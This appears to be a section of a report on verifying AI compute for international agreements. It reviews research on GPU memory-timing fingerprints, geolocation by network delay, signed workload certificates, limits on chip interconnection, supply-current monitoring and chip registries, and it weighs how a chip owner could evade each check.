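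Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They kept the RTX 5090 fully loaded for six hours and recorded its table 358 times, about once a minute. The median variation in an SM's timing was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average read time. A tenant could therefore record the table on the first day and check it again later. A change might mean the provider had moved the job to another GPU. The six-hour run doesn't show whether the table stays the same over months.

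A second test is meant to identify the type of GPU. The program reads 64 locations spread across the GPU's main memory, bypassing the caches, and software then divides the SMs into two groups, each with similar timings.

| GPU | SMs | Division found | Extra time to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | None | None |
| H200 | 132 | 66 and 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | 74 and 74 | 30 cycles |

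The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. A streaming multiprocessor (SM) reads memory attached to its own piece in 278 cycles and memory attached to the other in 308. A provider who rented out a V100 as a B200 would have trouble producing this pattern with an unmodified copy of the program. But the test included only one GPU of the H200's generation, so it doesn't show whether a tenant could tell an H200 from a cheaper H100.

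The study reports 100% accuracy in telling GPUs apart, but it compared only two GPUs, and they were different products. A classifier used the timings of each SM, with their average and spread removed, to match all 358 SMs to the correct GPU. A tenant could distinguish these two GPUs by counting SMs, since the RTX 5090 has 170 and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188. The result doesn't show that the method can tell two RTX 5090s apart, which a tenant would need in order to detect a swap for another GPU of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research to claim that GPUs of the same model can be told apart.

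Alpay and Alpay put the timings, the program's code and the network evidence described below into a "topology certificate", made up mostly of hashes, which a verifier can check without a GPU. The hashes show whether anyone changed the data after the certificate was made, but no key inside the GPU signs them. A provider who controls the host could therefore alter the timings before the program hashes them, or replay timings recorded on another GPU. Alpay and Alpay limit their guarantee to cooperative hosts, so it doesn't cover a provider who does this. The method seems most useful against a reseller who is careless, or who lies about the product but wouldn't write software to support the lie.

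The certificate also proves nothing about firmware, because a GPU with malicious firmware could have normal memory timings. The test cannot reveal other machines because it runs only on the GPU the tenant rented.

### Locating a machine from network delays

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond. If a machine answers a message within 0.79 milliseconds, the signal had at most half that time to travel each way, so the machine is within 0.5 × 0.79 × 200 = 79 km of the sender. If several computers at known locations time replies this way, the machine must be where the circles around them overlap, and the verifier can reject any claimed location outside that region.

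For the B200, Alpay and Alpay used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of devices that measure internet delays. They discarded one because it reported an impossibly short delay for its registered location. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The V100 had fewer probes nearby, and the method placed it only within 270 km.

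A separate run, for a machine said to be in Sofia, used 30 reference points, and its smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. Alpay and Alpay report that this run rejected 9 of 11 decoys, but their results table lists only ten, of which only Reykjavik passed. They used the network operator's identity to settle that case. This evidence is weaker than the delays because it doesn't rest on a physical limit.

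The owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A short delay therefore shows that whatever answered is nearby, but a long delay doesn't show that it is far away. An owner who wants to hide a machine's location can slow its replies until the circles of possible locations cover a continent.

The owner could also put an ordinary computer at the approved site to answer the probes while the GPU runs elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that the memory timings prevent this because an ordinary computer can't reproduce them. But in the B200 run, the probes timed the reply from an open network port, which a host can send without involving its GPU. Putting the memory timings and the probe results in one certificate doesn't prove that they came from the same place.

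A stronger version would have the GPU sign each challenge with its own private key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that this system would need several dozen reference servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The system would locate the GPU that holds the key, unless the owner had extracted the key and moved it to another device. Like the tenant's test, it can locate only machines that someone checks.

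### Certificates for completed work

An inspector needs to know more than which GPU is in a server. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the US research organisation RAND, break the task down into four checks:

- The developer's declarations of its work are accurate.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The known machines do no other work on a large scale.
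- The developer has no large groups of machines that it hasn't declared.

One proposal for the first three is a hardware-backed workload certificate, a statement signed by an AI chip about the work it has done. A TPM quote reports what a server booted, whereas a workload certificate would report, for example, that particular code and data produced a particular model. Mithril Security's AICert, mentioned earlier, does something similar for fine-tuning. In the version that Baker and colleagues outline, the process would work like this:

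1. The developer loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and where its model and data will be in memory.
2. The system software, which secure boot prevents the developer from replacing, compares the running job with the declaration or records data for a later check.
3. The software confirms that the model has the required properties, for instance by running a safety test. Confidential computing can keep the model hidden from the inspector.
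4. The chip signs the certificate and adds one to a securely stored count.

The chip's count of the certificates it has issued prevents the developer from hiding an inconvenient one. If the chip answers a fresh nonce with a count of 14, and the developer hands over 13 certificates, the inspector knows that one is missing.

The inspector can also add up computing time. Eight GPUs that run for 30 days provide 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 GPU-hours. If their certificates cover only 5,000, the developer has to explain the other 760. This check can reveal undeclared work on a listed server, but not an unlisted second server, because the calculation would include neither that server's work nor its available hours.

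The second step is unsolved. A developer might disguise the weights of a forbidden model as ordinary data, so the software can't assume the weights are where the declaration says. The developer might also connect unaltered chips to altered ones that issue no certificates. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip check the others before working with them, or that the main processor record the chips' identities in the certificate. The certificate would then need a trustworthy GPU inventory, which raises the difficulties described earlier.

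The scheme also needs chips that resist tampering by their owner. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation chips are robust enough, and note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated such features. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Limits on which chips may connect

Another proposal would make it harder to assemble a large training cluster. Training a leading model requires many chips that exchange data quickly, so a regulator could limit those exchanges. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs.

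In the "fixed set" design, attributed to a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and others, the manufacturer authorises a group of chips to exchange data at full speed, while each chip's connection to anything outside the group is slow. Ansari describes one version that would cap outside traffic at 1 GB per second. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identities of the chips it connects to and blocks connections beyond a permitted number. A regulator could raise or lower that number later.

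Both designs enforce a topology, whereas NVIDIA's PPCIE check only compares a topology with the expected one. PPCIE also covers only one server, while these limits would have to work across thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that no ordinary component can monitor a whole cluster. A server's main processor detects its own devices and network ports, and a switch detects what is plugged into it. Cluster management software monitors more, but the owner controls it. They suggest encrypting all traffic between chips and giving decryption keys only to permitted groups of chips. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink provides some of the necessary hardware, although NVIDIA built it to protect customers' data. A fixed set of chips also needs a secure way to admit replacements when chips fail.

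The limits might also fail to prevent large-scale training. Two groups of devices can each train a copy of the model on different data and occasionally average the changes. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if an owner compromised just a few devices, those devices could carry the averages between the groups.

Training methods that communicate rarely might not even need a compromised device. A full set of changes to the 140 GB model from the rental example would be about as large as the model, so sending it at 1 GB per second would take 140 seconds. INTELLECT-1, a decentralised training run, exchanged changes only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, sending the changes would take about 6% of the time. So far, such methods have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, and it's unclear whether they can keep up with the best centralised training.

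If manufacturers built a connection limit into every new chip, it would apply even to chips the owner had hidden, though it wouldn't reveal unlisted machines. It would not affect the millions of chips already sold.

### Reading the supply current

An inspector who distrusts a GPU can clamp a sensor around its power cable and record the current it draws, without any help from the GPU's software. The current follows patterns that depend on the GPU's work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, preprint, 24 November 2026) tests whether such a sensor can reveal training that an operator hides behind permitted work.

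According to Kimpson, two earlier studies built classifiers from examples of AI training and other work. The classifiers recognised training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but did worse against some disguises that weren't in the examples, and in one case detection fell to 43%. Kimpson instead recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so the inspector doesn't have to anticipate every disguise.

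The experiment used one H200 NVL GPU and a language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs, divided the recordings into five-second windows, and calculated 25 features of each window. Kimpson used some recordings of permitted work to train the software to recognize normal activity, and separate recordings to set the alarm threshold at a level that 5% of their windows exceeded. An alarm started when the software flagged three out of five consecutive windows.

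The disguises included alternating between training and inference, running both at once, varying the timing of training steps, and lowering the GPU's power limit. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows under every disguise. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, the shortest lasting 5.1 seconds, among periods of text generation. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, but an alarm was already on when 47 of them began.

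It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time. It raised none during text generation, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as about six an hour.

The method depends on honest recordings of the permitted work, and Kimpson shows several ways they can go wrong:

| Problem with the recordings | Result | Would the inspector notice? |
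|---|---|---|
| They contain only text generation | The alarm is on for 99.97% of idle time | Yes |
| Idle time is missing from the recordings that define normal work but present in those that set the threshold | The monitor misses all 188 episodes | No, because it raises no alarms |
| The operator trains while the inspector records the threshold data | The monitor misses training that runs alongside inference | No |
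| The operator trains while the inspector records normal work | Full fine-tuning can pass as normal | No |

In the third case, adding 18 windows of training to 340 honest ones was enough to corrupt the monitor. The added windows made up 5% of the enlarged set, so the threshold rose to the level of training. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor with known training. But the corrupted monitor still flagged more than 99% of training that ran alone, so the inspector has to test it with well-disguised training too.

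These failures seem to be the main obstacle. To make a reliable recording, the inspector has to be sure that the operator isn't training at the time, which is what the sensor is supposed to establish. The inspector could record permitted work on their own GPUs, as Baker and colleagues propose, but Kimpson didn't test whether such recordings work on another machine. Even on the same GPU, checks based on recordings from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days.

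An alarm also means only that the work is unlike what the operator declared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, so an inspector would have to investigate before accusing anyone. The experiment didn't test an operator who adjusted the disguise to defeat the detector, the disguise that had most often defeated the earlier classifiers, or a large model spread across many GPUs. A sensor on one GPU's cable also provides no information about GPUs without sensors.

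### How feasible are these proposals?

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but they conclude that an owner could probably get around methods based on chips or sensors until substantial further research is done. Ansari rated each of 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The 2025 judgements in the table are from Baker and colleagues, except the one on connection limits, which is from O'Gara and colleagues.

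| Method | Judgement in 2025 | Ansari's rating in 2026 | Can it reveal unlisted machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | Chips probably not secure enough, and some checks unsolved | Needs research and development | No |
| Limits on chip connections | Unclear which component should enforce them | Speculative in the chip, near-term for outside equipment | No |
| Power monitoring | Suits existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems | Deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work | Possibly, if it covers whole buildings |
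| Chip registry or chain of custody | Plausible for new chips, harder for existing ones | Near-term | Yes, if registered chips are missing |
| On-site inspection | A supplement that well-hidden sites could evade | Deployable | Sometimes |

The papers largely agree on the technology. They appear to differ on inspections because Ansari's scale measures whether a method is ready to use, while Baker and colleagues ask whether it would catch a determined cheat. For example, inspectors can already visit a data centre, but they may not know which building to visit. The two 2025 papers are not fully independent, since Kulp worked on both.

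They differ more on how secure the hardware has to be. Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect, because even a government can't afford to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and inspectors may find traces of tampering. But TEE.fail showed that one extracted key can sign false reports on any number of machines. Ansari's argument therefore applies better to physical changes to chips than to stolen keys, unless the inspector tracks each chip's key and notices when one chip appears to do the work of many.

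NVIDIA's PPCIE and Blackwell multi-GPU modes, described earlier, already support confidential computing across several GPUs within one server. Ansari's statement that this isn't yet supported, which relies on earlier work by Petrie and colleagues, is therefore out of date. Ansari's broader point still holds, because large training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and evidence about one server doesn't cover the whole run.

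### Finding machines that nobody declared

To find a hidden machine, an inspector needs information that doesn't come from the owner's list. Chip manufacturing is a good source. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make the most advanced types of chip in 2023, so a registry could record each AI chip before it reaches a buyer. The inspector could then ask the buyer to show a random sample of its registered chips.

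Suppose the registry shows that a developer bought 10,000 GPUs, and the developer has secretly moved 100 of them to another site. An inspector who asks to check 300 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. A signed report can identify each GPU, but a GPU at the secret site could also produce one, so the inspector has to see each selected GPU in person or combine its signature with a reliable location test.

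A registry can't account for chips bought before it existed, smuggled, or made in an unmonitored factory. Satellite images, heat readings and electricity records may reveal a large data centre, but an owner could hide one underground or inside a building that appears to have another purpose. Splitting the work among many small sites would make the search even harder.

Baker and colleagues therefore also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence gathering. A project involving many people is hard to keep secret, and OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. These methods need little new technology and could expose a hidden site, but nobody knows how reliably they would work. A developer could use a small, carefully chosen team, and it may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.
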